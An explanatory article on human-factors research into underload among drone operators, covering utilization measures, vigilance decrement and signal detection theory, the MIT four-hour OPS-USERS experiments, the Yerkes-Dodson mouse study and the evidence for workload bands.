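# Deliberately raising task load to keep drone operators engaged

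## What underload is and how an operator's load is measured

Underload is a load so low that a person's attention or performance suffers. It occurs in jobs where automation does most of the work and a person stands by in case it fails, such as running a process plant, sitting at the wheel of a car that steers itself, or supervising drones. Human-factors researchers call such a job supervisory control. The person sets goals for the automation, watches it, and intervenes occasionally. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, which reports an experiment with four-hour simulated missions, begins by noting that current drone operators report significant boredom and that their systems will probably become more automated.

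Some remedies for underload deliberately raise the operator's load. A designer can give the operator more vehicles or a secondary task, which is work done alongside supervision that the mission does not strictly need at that moment. The automation can also return a task it could do itself (a returned task). The software can insert a synthetic event, which is an artificial signal, target or fault that requires a response, with or without feedback on whether the operator caught it. It can also issue variable-rate alerts, which prompt the operator to look at the display at a changing frequency and require no set response. Whether any of these methods helps depends on what goes wrong when the operator has little to do.

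### A quiet hour with four drones

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulator that fairly represents a drone operator's work. One operator supervises four drones on a mission against air-defence targets. The drones take off with a complete plan and fly it themselves. The operator follows their progress on a map, changes the plan when a threat area moves, orders a drone out of a holding pattern, requests a later deadline when a drone is running late, and gives the commands to arm and fire. A second screen shows status readouts and a chat box.

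When nothing unexpected happens, the operator has little on that list to do. The remaining work is watching four icons move slowly along their lines, health messages that stay normal, and a chat box that receives no new messages.

The danger is that an operator doesn't notice when a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time from when the problem starts until the operator recognises it as waiting time. It can last seconds or minutes, and the drone stays in a degraded state throughout. Operators can lose awareness because too many things compete for their attention or because they are bored or complacent. In their model, such lapses cut the number of drones one person could handle by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions.

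Civil aviation is moving the same way. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) reports that, as of November 2024, five US operators were certified to deliver packages in limited areas with remote pilots jointly managing a larger number of drones beyond their line of sight.

### Task load, workload, engagement and vigilance

Discussions of drone operators' work tend to confuse four concepts. Task load is the demand the job places on the operator, counted in events, tasks or vehicles per unit of time. Workload is the effort a particular operator needs to meet those demands. Engagement is attention to the supervised system, which shows in looking, acting and responding. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect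 rare but critical stimuli.

Two drone operators on a night patrol might each have to make six decisions an hour. One spends the rest of her time searching grainy infrared video for a person on foot. Her task load is low, but her workload is high because it is exhausting to search for something that almost never appears. Her engagement is also high, since she keeps watching the screen. After forty minutes, though, she may miss a figure she would have caught at the start, because her vigilance has dropped even though she is still engaged. The other operator reads his phone between decisions. His task load is the same as hers, but his workload is slight and he is hardly engaged.

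Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite findings that staying vigilant under stress is hard mental work. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed driving studies and found that people often rate their workload and engagement lower after partly automated driving than after driving themselves. But they also argue that focusing on an undemanding task depletes attention. A low workload rating is therefore weak evidence that watching took no effort.

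Those ratings usually come from the NASA Task Load Index, which despite its name measures workload. After the session, the operator marks 21-point scales for mental, physical and temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire covers engagement, with items such as "my mind is wandering very much". Questionnaires given after the session can't show when during the hour attention lapsed. Eye tracking, heart rate and probe signals can, but a probe that requires a response adds a task, which is a problem when studying underload.

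### Utilization

Engineers like a number they can compute before anyone sits down at the console. Utilization is the share of mission time an operator spends carrying out tasks in the interface. If tasks of type *i* arrive *nᵢ* times an hour and each takes *tᵢ* seconds, then

U = Σ (nᵢ × tᵢ) / 3,600

Suppose that in one hour an operator handles six replanning requests of 40 seconds each, two target identifications of 30 seconds each and ten chat messages of 6 seconds each. The total is 240 + 60 + 60 = 360 seconds of work, so U = 360/3,600 = 0.10. Adding twelve synthetic events an hour, at 15 seconds each, would add 180 seconds and raise U to 0.15.

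The 0.10 is required utilization, the share of time the operator must spend on mission tasks. Operators also create work for themselves, such as reopening a schedule that needed no changes or moving a waypoint slightly to see what happens. If the log for that same hour, without the synthetic events, shows 504 seconds of activity, utilization is 0.14, of which 0.04 is self-imposed.

Queueing theorists write the same ratio as ρ = λ/μ, the arrival rate of tasks divided by the rate at which the operator can complete them. Saephan and Sadler applied it to a pilot who makes the radio calls for several air taxis. They took call durations from recordings of pilots in a simulator and ran 1,000 simulated half-hours for each fleet size. With four aircraft, the pilot had roughly 70 calls an hour to make, at about 14.7 seconds each, and was busy 28 percent of the time. With twelve aircraft, there were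 roughly 210 calls an hour of 13.8 seconds each, and the pilot was busy 80 percent of the time.

An average like this doesn't show whether calls are bunched together. Among the runs Saephan and Sadler plotted for a given fleet size, those with the lowest utilization had dense clusters of calls separated by long idle stretches, and their queues were longer than those in the middling runs. An operator in such a run is underloaded and overloaded within the same half-hour. The model also assumes the pilot can switch between calls instantly, which Saephan and Sadler concede is unrealistic.

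The formula doesn't count watching, so the woman straining at the infrared video and the man with the phone have the same utilization. Cummings and Mitchell define utilization more broadly, counting perception and thought devoted to a task as well as action, but still call it a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of interaction together. A log of interface activity records only the action. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings use the operator's busy time as a surrogate for workload in simulations. This surrogate could miss most of the effort in a job that consists mostly of watching.

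### Hits, misses and false alarms

How well someone watches must be measured separately from load. Systematic study began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting for U-boats missed more and more blips as a patrol went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes his clock test. A pointer moved 0.3 inch every second around a blank dial, and the subject pressed a key on the rare occasions when it moved 0.6 inch. Correct detections dropped sharply from the first half-hour to the second, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. This is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection or a slowing of response as monitoring continues. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

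The fall in detection and the slowing of responses may be separate failures. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, which is deciding whether a rare signal is there, from arousal vigilance, which is responding quickly to something that always needs a response. An operator uses executive vigilance to spot a figure in infrared video and arousal vigilance to acknowledge an alarm. The two do not always change together. In one experiment Hemmerich and colleagues cite, caffeine improved arousal vigilance, while moderate exercise reduced the decline in executive vigilance.

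A falling detection rate can itself have two quite different causes, and signal detection theory separates them. When a signal is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). When none is present, a report is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F yield two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells signals from non-signals. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the operator requires before reporting a signal. Many papers use a related index, β, instead of c.

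Suppose an operator catches 84 percent of real targets in the first hour and wrongly reports 16 percent of harmless objects. Then d′ is about 2 and c is 0. By the fourth hour she catches only 69 percent of targets, and her false alarms have dropped to 7 percent. Her d′ is still about 2, but c has risen to 0.5. She can tell targets from harmless objects as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them, which looks like failing attention if only the catch rate is measured. Had her false alarms risen to 31 percent instead, d′ would have halved to about 1 with c still at 0, and she would have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects.

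Observers commonly become more reluctant to report signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, an older chapter from the US National Research Council, attributes much of the decrement to this growing caution, perhaps because observers learn how rare signals really are. They seem to lose sensitivity mainly on very demanding displays, where signals are hard to make out, events come fast or the task taxes memory. Hemmerich and colleagues review a newer experiment that found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more attentional lapses together, but in follow-ups with the same method, only the criterion and the lapses were robust predictors.

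Frequent artificial events may make operators more willing to report a signal without making them better at detecting one, in which case hits and false alarms rise together. On a live mission, it is hard to tell whether operators are detecting better or just reporting more readily, because nobody knows how many chances for a false alarm there were in an hour of watching.

### Why detection falls, and what extra work should do about it

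The resource-depletion account fits the woman at the infrared screen. On this account, the demanding work of picking rare signals out of noise uses up her limited cognitive resources faster than she can restore them, and her attention lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks caused performance to decline more steeply. If this is right, adding work causes more lapses because it uses the same resources, and the operator needs rest instead. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, object that decades of research have produced no agreed definition of cognitive resources, and that the brain's energy use barely differs between effort and rest.

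Underload theorists would say that monotony bores the man with the phone and lowers his arousal, so he either works mechanically (the mindlessness account) or drifts into private thoughts. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues list a study in which people did worse on a less demanding task than on a dual task, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. On this account, added work should help as long as it breaks the monotony, but a chore that soon becomes routine would do little for someone already working out of habit. Added work could also raise arousal too far. Chong and Baldwin tie arousal to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus whose baseline firing, when too high or too low, makes relevant and irrelevant stimuli harder to tell apart.

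Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who studied car automation, suggested in their theory of malleable attentional resources that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to match demand. Under this theory, an operator who has had almost nothing to do for an hour temporarily has less attention to give, and an emergency that a busier colleague could manage may overwhelm her. Adding work throughout the quiet period should therefore keep capacity up, but adding it during the emergency only increases a load that is already too high.

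In opportunity-cost models, capacity stays constant, and people continually weigh, mostly without awareness, the value of staying on the task against the value of doing something else. The kind of work added therefore matters more than the amount. Useful or rewarding work raises the value of staying, while work that feels pointless lowers it and may cause attention to drift sooner. An absorbing secondary task can also draw attention away from the drones. Chong and Baldwin describe a vigilance experiment in which rewards for good performance improved results and prolonged engagement, though Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which the benefit lasted only briefly.

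In a related proposal, the resource-control account, attentional resources also stay constant. Mind-wandering is the default state in this account, and the executive control that prevents it weakens with time. Extra work could help by drawing the operator's attention back to the display, at least until control over the extra work weakens too.

Researchers disagree about whether the vigilance decrement is a real phenomenon or a product of laboratory displays. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two views. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays for boring people and depriving them of agency, while Joel Warm and his colleagues hold that automation pushes operators into monitoring however good the display is. Hemmerich and colleagues argue that the decrement is real, citing declines in realistic automated driving and in military monitoring.

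Their September 2025 review does not settle the causes. They find evidence of harm from both high and low demand. In one recent experiment, performance held up only at an intermediate load, as the inverted-U curve predicts, but the effect has not always replicated. The evidence is therefore thin for a workload band, a range of load within which people supposedly perform best.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes older experiments with more complex displays, which also gave mixed results. Harry Jerison had observers watch three displays at once and found a decrement from the first signal onward. Jack Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement, but detection was far from perfect throughout. Extra complexity can evidently reduce the decline in detection while still leaving many misses, so a designer has to check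 the level of detection as well as how it changes over time.

The slope is also an average across operators, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely show the same smooth early drop. People also differ in what they experience as a high or low load.

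## Checking whether the load is too low, and what more frequent prompts do

An operator with little to do may still be performing well, so before adding work, a designer should check whether operators are missing things and whether they would miss fewer if they had more to do. The most direct way to check is to vary the required work and measure the effect. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this several times on the same drone simulator, OPS-USERS.

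In the simulator, one operator supervises four vehicles, one of them armed, that search an area for hidden targets, track the ones they find and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles steer themselves, and an automated planner divides the tasks among them. The operator marks places to search, identifies each new target as hostile, unknown or friendly, answers chat messages from a command centre and approves every weapon launch. At fixed intervals, the software prompts the operator to replan, which means comparing the current schedule with the planner's latest proposal and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. Operators can also replan at any other time. The researchers varied the task load by changing the interval between prompts.

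### Four hours with a prompt every 10, 20 or 30 minutes

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes the slowest version. Thirty-nine people each flew a four-hour mission, and software failures spoiled the data from nine of them. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. One of the four targets became discoverable at the start of each hour, so nobody could finish early. Each person received prompts every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and had snacks, magazines, phones, a spare monitor with internet access and each other for company. Everyone received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013) is the journal article on this experiment.

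Required utilization averaged only 1.87 percent, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Total utilization averaged 11.4 percent, or 27 minutes, because operators made work for themselves. The average operator replanned 190 times without a prompt, roughly once every 75 seconds, and created 180 search tasks that nobody had requested. The simulator prompted even the busiest group to replan only about two dozen times.

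The three groups differed significantly in required utilization but not in total utilization. Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable at low workload and crave at least a moderate amount. Nine people in a later experiment on the same simulator behaved similarly. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues report 2.1 percent required utilization and 14.6 percent total utilization in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*.

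Hart also classified every moment of the video by where the operator's attention was. Operators spent 34 percent of the time in directed attention, watching or using the interface and doing nothing else. They spent 22 percent in divided attention, for example eating with their eyes on the screen, and 44 percent distracted, paying no attention to the interface. Most of the distraction came from phones, homework, email and books. Directed attention fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second, was about 20 points below its starting level in the third, and then levelled off.

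The performance results make the case for underload less clear. Operators took 8.6 seconds on average to respond to a replanning prompt, and they answered 89 percent of the command centre's questions correctly. The vehicles tracked the targets they had found 97 percent of the time, though this was mostly due to the planner. *Boredom and distraction* reports that reaction times to system-generated events generally fell over the four hours, even as directed attention declined. Practice may explain the improvement, but a vigilance decrement would have slowed reactions.

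Other results showed some harm, mostly to a minority of operators. Five of the 30 operators never destroyed a hostile target. When Hart grouped operators by how well they did at that task, the lowest group had been distracted 56 percent of the time and the highest group 41 percent. The average operator also lost track of about one target.

### The operator who argued about politics

The best performer was a 19-year-old student who hardly spoke and gave the mission her undivided attention 75 percent of the time. The second-best was a 28-year-old man with military experience who spent about two hours of the mission in an intense political debate. On a combined score from 0 (perfect) to 8 (worst), she scored 0.23 and he scored 0.28.

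He managed this by turning back to the mission on his screen about 42 times an hour during the debate, or about once every minute and a half. The woman he was arguing with, who worked on a project on her own laptop when he turned to his drones, did not make the top eight.

Published figures for his attention differ. Hart lists him as 45 percent directed and 37 percent distracted. Mkrtchyan and colleagues, who later modelled a system of audible alerts on his habits, list him as 37 percent directed and 45 percent distracted. *Boredom and distraction* puts his distraction at almost one-third. By any of these figures, he ignored the mission for a large part of the session and still nearly won.

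Hart singled out this one person after seeing the scores, so his case can't show that switching attention causes good performance. With four targets in four hours, an operator might also do well by happening to look up at the right moments. Two others in the top eight were distracted about 70 percent of the time. But his case shows why total distraction is a poor measure of danger. Two operators can each look away for an hour in total, one for a minute at a time and the other in a single stretch. If a drone in trouble can wait two minutes for help, only the second operator is likely to be too late.

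### Why the slow prompts were a weak test

Hart intended the three prompt rates to produce utilizations of 15, 10 and 5 percent, but the required utilizations were 2.41, 1.69 and 1.58 percent. The busiest and quietest groups differed by 0.83 percentage points, or two minutes of work over four hours. The 20-minute and 30-minute groups differed by about 16 seconds. The experiment added too little required work to show how more of it affects a bored operator.

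The small difference also undermines the idea that operators top up their work to a preferred level. If they had instead fiddled with the interface at a rate unrelated to the prompts, total utilization would have been 0.83 points higher in the busiest group than in the quietest. Individual operators varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of 3.36 points, so groups of about ten people would almost certainly have shown no significant difference, which is what Hart found. If operators had been compensating for missing work, the group with the fewest prompts should have made the most work for itself, but self-imposed utilization did not differ significantly between groups either.

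Comparing individual operators gives a better argument for adding work. Those with higher total utilization found and destroyed targets faster and tended to direct more attention to the mission (a correlation of 0.43). Hart suggests that higher utilization may therefore be the key to better attention and performance.

Nearly all of that utilization was voluntary, however, and attentive people may have chosen to do more. Success also creates activity, because an operator who has just found a hostile target has good reason to replan so that the armed drone goes after it. Neither explanation implies that making an inattentive person click more often would help.

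The extra activity also had drawbacks. Each additional percentage point of total utilization was associated with a drop of 0.64 points in the share of time the vehicles tracked their targets. Hart attributes this drop to operators interrupting the planner. Busier operators also answered the command centre's questions less accurately.

Required work on its own looks even less promising. Operators with more required work took longer to answer chat questions (a correlation of 0.50) and to create the search tasks that the command centre requested (0.44). Hart explains the slowing with the theory of malleable attentional resources, which predicts the opposite pattern. In that theory, capacity shrinks when demand is low, so operators with the least required work should react most slowly. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, since time spent on chat messages counts towards required utilization,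 and operators who answer slowly would score higher on both measures.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

An earlier experiment used much more frequent prompts. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) compared intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Thirty-three people took part in ten-minute missions with ten targets to find, and utilization ranged from 30 to 70 percent.

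Faster replanning raised workload and made the whole system perform worse. The decline was not entirely steady, since Hart describes the 45-second interval as the best of the three. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance, while those who worked with the planner performed better with less effort. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that about 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating.

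The software asked operators to replan every 120 seconds, but even the cooperative ones did so more often, which led Hart to test much longer intervals.

Clare and his co-authors then gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, anywhere from one second to six minutes, or to switch the prompts off. Each operator flew three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. More operators changed the 120-second setting (21) than the 30-second setting (17) or the 45-second one (16). But the starting value still strongly influenced the interval they used. Averaged over the mission, the median interval stayed at 30 and 45 seconds in the two faster conditions and fell only to 93 seconds in the slowest.

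Missions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly lower system performance, even though the operators could have slowed the prompts down. A designer who sets too high a rate therefore can't count on operators to correct it. By contrast, Maere, Clare and Cummings report in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that operators favoured particular intervals, whatever interval they started with. They also report that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well, a trade-off also seen in Hart's four-hour missions.

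These operators all had enough work, with utilization of 30 percent or more, so the experiments show how too many prompts harm a fairly busy person. Hart's groups show the effect of raising required work from 1.6 to 2.4 percent. None of these experiments tested a rise from 2 percent to 10 or 15, which is what a designer would want to know about.

### Comparing the slow and fast missions

Hart compared the 30 operators from the four-hour missions with 31 sets of results from the 45-second condition. After rescaling the scores, Hart found both the best and the worst results among the operators with little to do.

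| | Slow prompts (Hart) | Fast prompts (Cummings and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission length | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Interval between prompts | 10, 20 or 30 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Targets to find | 4 | 10 |
| Hostile targets to destroy | 2 | 5 |
| Utilization | 5–18% | 30–70% |
| Operators who destroyed no hostile targets | 5 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Operators who destroyed all of them | More than a third | 0 of 31 |

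Hart concludes that some people perform at their best under low workload and others at their worst, and that performance does not necessarily drop when workload is low, although the inverted-U curve predicts that it will. Hart may be right, but the number of hostile targets alone could produce the same pattern.

If every operator had a 60 percent chance of destroying any given hostile target, whatever the workload, 36 percent of them would destroy both targets when there were two (0.6²) and 16 percent would destroy neither (0.4²). With five targets, only 8 percent would destroy all five (0.6⁵) and 1 percent would destroy none (0.4⁵). These figures are close to the observed ones, even though the calculation leaves out differences in skill and any effect of workload. Real operators surely do differ in skill, and Hart's score also counts speed, but we should still expect a wider spread of scores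 when there are fewer targets to hit.

The four-hour missions also gave operators more time to recover from an oversight. An operator could overlook a target for 20 minutes and still destroy it, while in the short missions time ran out. Sixteen of the 39 people Hart recruited had already taken part in the fast experiment. Hart concedes that the simulation did not fully control how the hidden targets moved, so operators did not all face equivalent scenarios. The comparison also used only the best of the three fast conditions, which makes moderate load look better than it was on average.

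Still, the comparison is evidence that a low workload does not always lead to poor performance. More than a third of the operators destroyed every hostile target, even though the mission required less than 3 percent of their time.

### What to check before adding work

A designer can start by running the job as it is, for full-length shifts, and splitting the logged work into required and self-imposed tasks. If operators already do several times what the mission needs, it is worth finding out why. Some of the extra work may come from boredom and some from correcting a poor plan. Hart admits that a more robust planner would have spared participants frustration. A better interface can also reduce unnecessary adjustments. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) let operators on the same simulator choose what the planner should prioritise.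 Those who could select several objectives at once changed their choices less often than those limited to one.

The same split matters in a trial of added work. Suppose self-imposed utilization is 9.5 percent and the designer adds prompts that take up 5 percent of the operator's time. If self-imposed utilization then drops to 4.5 percent, the operator is no busier than before and has less choice about when to act.

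Missed events are the best evidence of harm, provided the designer also records what was happening when each miss occurred. Misses that follow long absences from the screen in quiet periods suggest underload. If the operator missed an event while dealing with two others, extra tasks would probably make things worse. If the operator was looking straight at the display and still missed the event, the cause may be a vigilance problem or a bad display. Collecting enough cases takes time, since with four critical events per shift and a miss rate of one in ten, it takes about 25 shifts to observe ten misses.

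Averages can also hide large differences between participants. In Hart's experiment, individuals directed their attention to the task for 10 to 75 percent of the session and were distracted for 7 to 79 percent. Groups can differ widely too. The nine students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' experiment had a load and temptations similar to those of Hart's participants, but were distracted only 12 percent of the time, against 44 percent. They had a low average tendency to boredom and wore headphones throughout. The amount of required work therefore does not by itself determine whether people stop paying attention.

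The traits that make a good operator can depend on the load. People who played video games did worse at destroying targets in Hart's slow missions, but in the fast ones they cooperated more with the planner and performed better. If only a few operators miss events, giving everyone more to do would burden those who are coping well, and shorter shifts or different staffing may be a better remedy. Each person needs to be observed over several shifts to distinguish an operator who struggles with quiet work from one who had a bad day.

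## Choosing a target: is there a best band of workload?

A designer who decides that operators have too little to do still has to decide how much work to add. The common answer is a workload band. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research for a band of 40 to 70 percent utilization and report that remote pilots perform worse outside it. By that standard, four aircraft were too few in their air-taxi simulation, twelve were too many, and six to ten were acceptable. They warn that the ideal range may depend heavily on the application.

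The upper and lower limits on workload need separate evidence. Busy operators can fall behind because tasks pile up, but that doesn't show how bored operators behave. People tend to treat the limits as a pair because of the inverted-U curve, which they usually trace to an experiment on mice.

### The mice behind the inverted U

In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908), Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained 40 "dancing" mice to enter a white box rather than a black one. A mouse that started into the black box got an electric shock. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it went three days without a mistake. They measured how quickly it learned by the number of trials before those three days.

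| Telling the boxes apart | Shock strengths tried | Mice per strength | Shock with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, from 135 to 420 units | 4 | 420 units |
| Medium | 3, at about 125, 300 and 500 units | 4 | 300 units |
| Hard | 4, from 135 to 420 units | 2 | 195 units |

In the medium and hard conditions, the mice learned fastest at an intermediate shock strength, which produces the inverted-U curve. In the easy condition, they learned fastest at the strongest shock. Yerkes and Dodson did not look for a turning point beyond 420 units because they did not want to injure the animals. They also admitted that they might have missed the best strength in the medium condition because they tested only three.

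Applying the 1908 result to drone operators means replacing mice with people, shocks with workload, and speed of learning with performance on a job the person already knows. Engineers often skip over these substitutions. Savla and Frazzoli (2011), in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, cite the 1908 paper for a law that human performance rises with mental arousal up to a point and then falls. But Yerkes and Dodson did not test people or measure arousal. The shock was also a punishment for a mistake, so its nearest equivalent in a control room would be a reprimand for every missed target, not a higher workload.

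Even if the analogy held, it would be a poor argument for a single best band. Yerkes and Dodson mainly concluded that the best shock strength depended on how difficult the discrimination was. By analogy, each kind of operator task would have its own best workload, and on easy tasks performance might not decline at any load a designer would try.

Psychologists have also objected to the law's wider use. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson*, an article for teachers, calls it "Lore, not Law" and points readers to a 2015 paper by Corbett on work stress, titled "From law to folklore". An inverted U may still be right for operators. Performance surely falls if the load gets high enough, and it may well fall if there is nothing to do for hours. But the mouse experiments give us no reason to expect the peak at any particular level of workload.

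### Where the 70 percent ceiling comes from

Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, call the ceiling robust and trace it to three studies. Schmidt (1978) applied a queueing model to simulated air traffic control and found that the average delay to a task rose rapidly as the controller's utilization went from 65 to 75 percent. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had operators redirect cruise missiles and found that performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and others found the effect again in a 2010 experiment in which operators worked with planning software to control several drones.

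Schmidt's result reveals the least about people, because delays rise this way in any queue, whoever is doing the work. In the simple model that Saephan and Sadler used, tasks arrive at random and one person handles them in turn. The average wait before that person starts on a task is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per task and ρ is utilization. With 15-second tasks, the average wait is 15 seconds at 50 percent utilization, 35 seconds at 70 percent, 60 seconds at 80 percent and 135 seconds at 90 percent. A machine that never tired would produce the same delays. Nothing special happens at 70 percent either. The curve simply gets steeper, and how much delay is too much depends on the mission.

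A designer can therefore calculate a ceiling on utilization from the delay the mission can tolerate. If a drone can wait 35 seconds on average, 15-second tasks allow 70 percent utilization. If it can wait only 10 seconds, the ceiling drops to 40 percent, the lower limit Saephan and Sadler cite. With 60-second tasks and a tolerable wait of 35 seconds, the ceiling is 37 percent.

The missile experiment is better evidence because it measured performance, but it covers only one kind of task. The 2010 experiment may add little. If it is the one with replanning prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, utilization ranged from 30 to 70 percent, so hardly anyone can have exceeded the ceiling.

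Donmez and colleagues show that high load affects attention as well as the length of the queue. They had 74 people supervise simulated teams of different kinds of unmanned vehicles, and found that vehicles waited longer because of inefficient operator attention when utilization was high. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation made it reproduce the data more accurately and better predict results for other vehicle teams. This supports some upper limit on load, but it would do so whether waits lengthened steadily or changed suddenly at 70 percent.

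Lee and colleagues' own experiment found no sudden change. Twenty-eight students with no experience of air traffic control directed aircraft through a simulated sector. Each time an aircraft was highlighted, the student could slow it down, speed it up or leave its speed alone. An error meant the aircraft came too close to another. Students alternated between breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds and continuous work lasting between 75 seconds and four minutes. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of each break, so it was as low as 33 percent just after a long break and climbed to about 90 percent by the end of the work period.

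The probability of an error followed a straight line:

P(error) = 0.235 + 0.136 × U

The fitted line gives an error rate of 28 percent at 33 percent utilization, 33 percent at 70 percent utilization and 36 percent at 90 percent utilization. The slope was statistically significant, but judging by the reported test statistic, utilization explained less than 1 percent of the variation in errors between 15-second stretches of work.

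Utilization in this design also measures how long the student had been working since the last break, so the extra errors could come from high utilization or from time without a break. The straight line can't be extended to a bored operator, because a student at 33 percent utilization had just rested for half a minute, which is very different from being bored for an hour.

Seventy percent is a reasonable warning level for jobs that resemble these, but a designer would be wrong to assume that filling an operator's time up to that level is safe.

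### The missing lower limit

There is much less evidence for a lower limit. Saephan and Sadler credit the 40 percent figure to Cummings and Guerlain's missile experiment, but Lee and colleagues mention only the 70 percent ceiling when they describe that experiment. Its purpose was to predict how many vehicles one person could control, so it is an unlikely source of evidence about underload.

Finding a lower limit would require an experiment that raises the required work in steps from near zero, in sessions long enough for people to get bored. There would be evidence of a limit if performance improved up to some level of load and then stopped improving. Nobody seems to have done this experiment with drone operators. Hart came closest in the four-hour missions, where every operator was far below 40 percent utilization, and found no general fall in performance.

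Researchers at Oregon State University base their two limits on a workload score rather than utilization. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots who supervise delivery drones for the company Wing. The pilots wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, glasses that tracked their pupils, blinks and gaze, a microphone, and armbands that measured electrical activity in their forearm muscles. A meter on the table measured noise.

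After the session, an algorithm used these recordings to estimate seven components of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech, gross motor, fine motor and tactile. It also produced an overall score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues classify scores below 20 as underload, 20 to 59 as normal, and 60 or more as overload.

These cut-offs appear in the description of the algorithm, which does not derive them from any change in pilots' performance. A score of 18 therefore doesn't show by itself that a pilot is underloaded. That would take evidence that pilots who score 18 miss more than pilots who score 25.

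The score also uses measurements of the pilot's eyes and heart, so unlike utilization it can reflect the effort of watching, which makes it better suited to a job that is mostly watching. It is harder to plan with, though, because a designer can't calculate it from task times alone. Adams and colleagues built a separate model of the pilots' tasks, in a program called IMPRINT Pro, to predict workload.

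### A queueing model with a best level of busyness

Savla and Frazzoli build an optimum directly into a model of the operator. Their aim is to decide when software should hand over the next task. They describe how busy the operator has recently been with a number x, which is close to 0 after a long idle period and close to 1 after a long stretch of continuous work. It changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

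where b is 1 while the operator is working on a task and 0 while she is not. The constant τ determines how quickly the past stops mattering. With τ at 300 seconds, a value they use in a simulation, an operator who starts at x = 0.10 and works for one minute goes up to 0.26. If she then has nothing to do for ten minutes, she drops to about 0.04.

The time she needs for a task depends on the value of x when she starts it. In one of their numerical examples, a standard task takes

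S(x) = 229x² − 267x + 99 seconds

This curve is U-shaped. The task takes an operator 99 seconds if she has been idle for a long time, 75 seconds at x = 0.10 and 40 seconds at x = 0.30. She is fastest at x = 0.58, at 21 seconds. Beyond that she slows down again, to 44 seconds at x = 0.90 and 61 seconds at x = 1.

The software can't interrupt a task once the operator has begun it, so it can influence x only by choosing when to release the next one. Savla and Frazzoli prove that when all tasks are the same size, a simple threshold on x gives the highest output. If the operator is free and x is at or below the threshold, the software releases the next task. If x is above the threshold, she rests while the task stays in the queue, and no task is dropped.

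The best threshold is higher than 0.58, the level at which she works fastest. Keeping her at 0.58 requires a lot of rest, and she gets more done by working slightly slower and resting less. When τ is very long, x settles close to her utilization, and she completes 3,600 × x / S(x) tasks an hour. This rate is highest at about x = 0.66, where a task takes 22 seconds and she completes 105 an hour. She would complete 99 an hour at 0.58, and only 59 if she never rested.

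Savla and Frazzoli also prove that tasks of mixed sizes allow a higher output than identical tasks with the same average size. Doubling the length of a task less than doubles the rest the operator then needs to get back to the threshold, so varying the sizes reduces the total rest. They suggest repackaging work into more uneven tasks. The result follows from the equation for x, and they test it in simulations rather than on people.

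Very little in the model comes from measurement. Savla and Frazzoli assume the equation for x, and they say the Yerkes-Dodson law inspired the link between busyness and speed. They took the specific U-shaped curve from their earlier work with human operators, but they call that experimental justification "loose". The model also leaves out accuracy, so errors don't count against a fast operator. They planned to add accuracy and run more extensive experiments.

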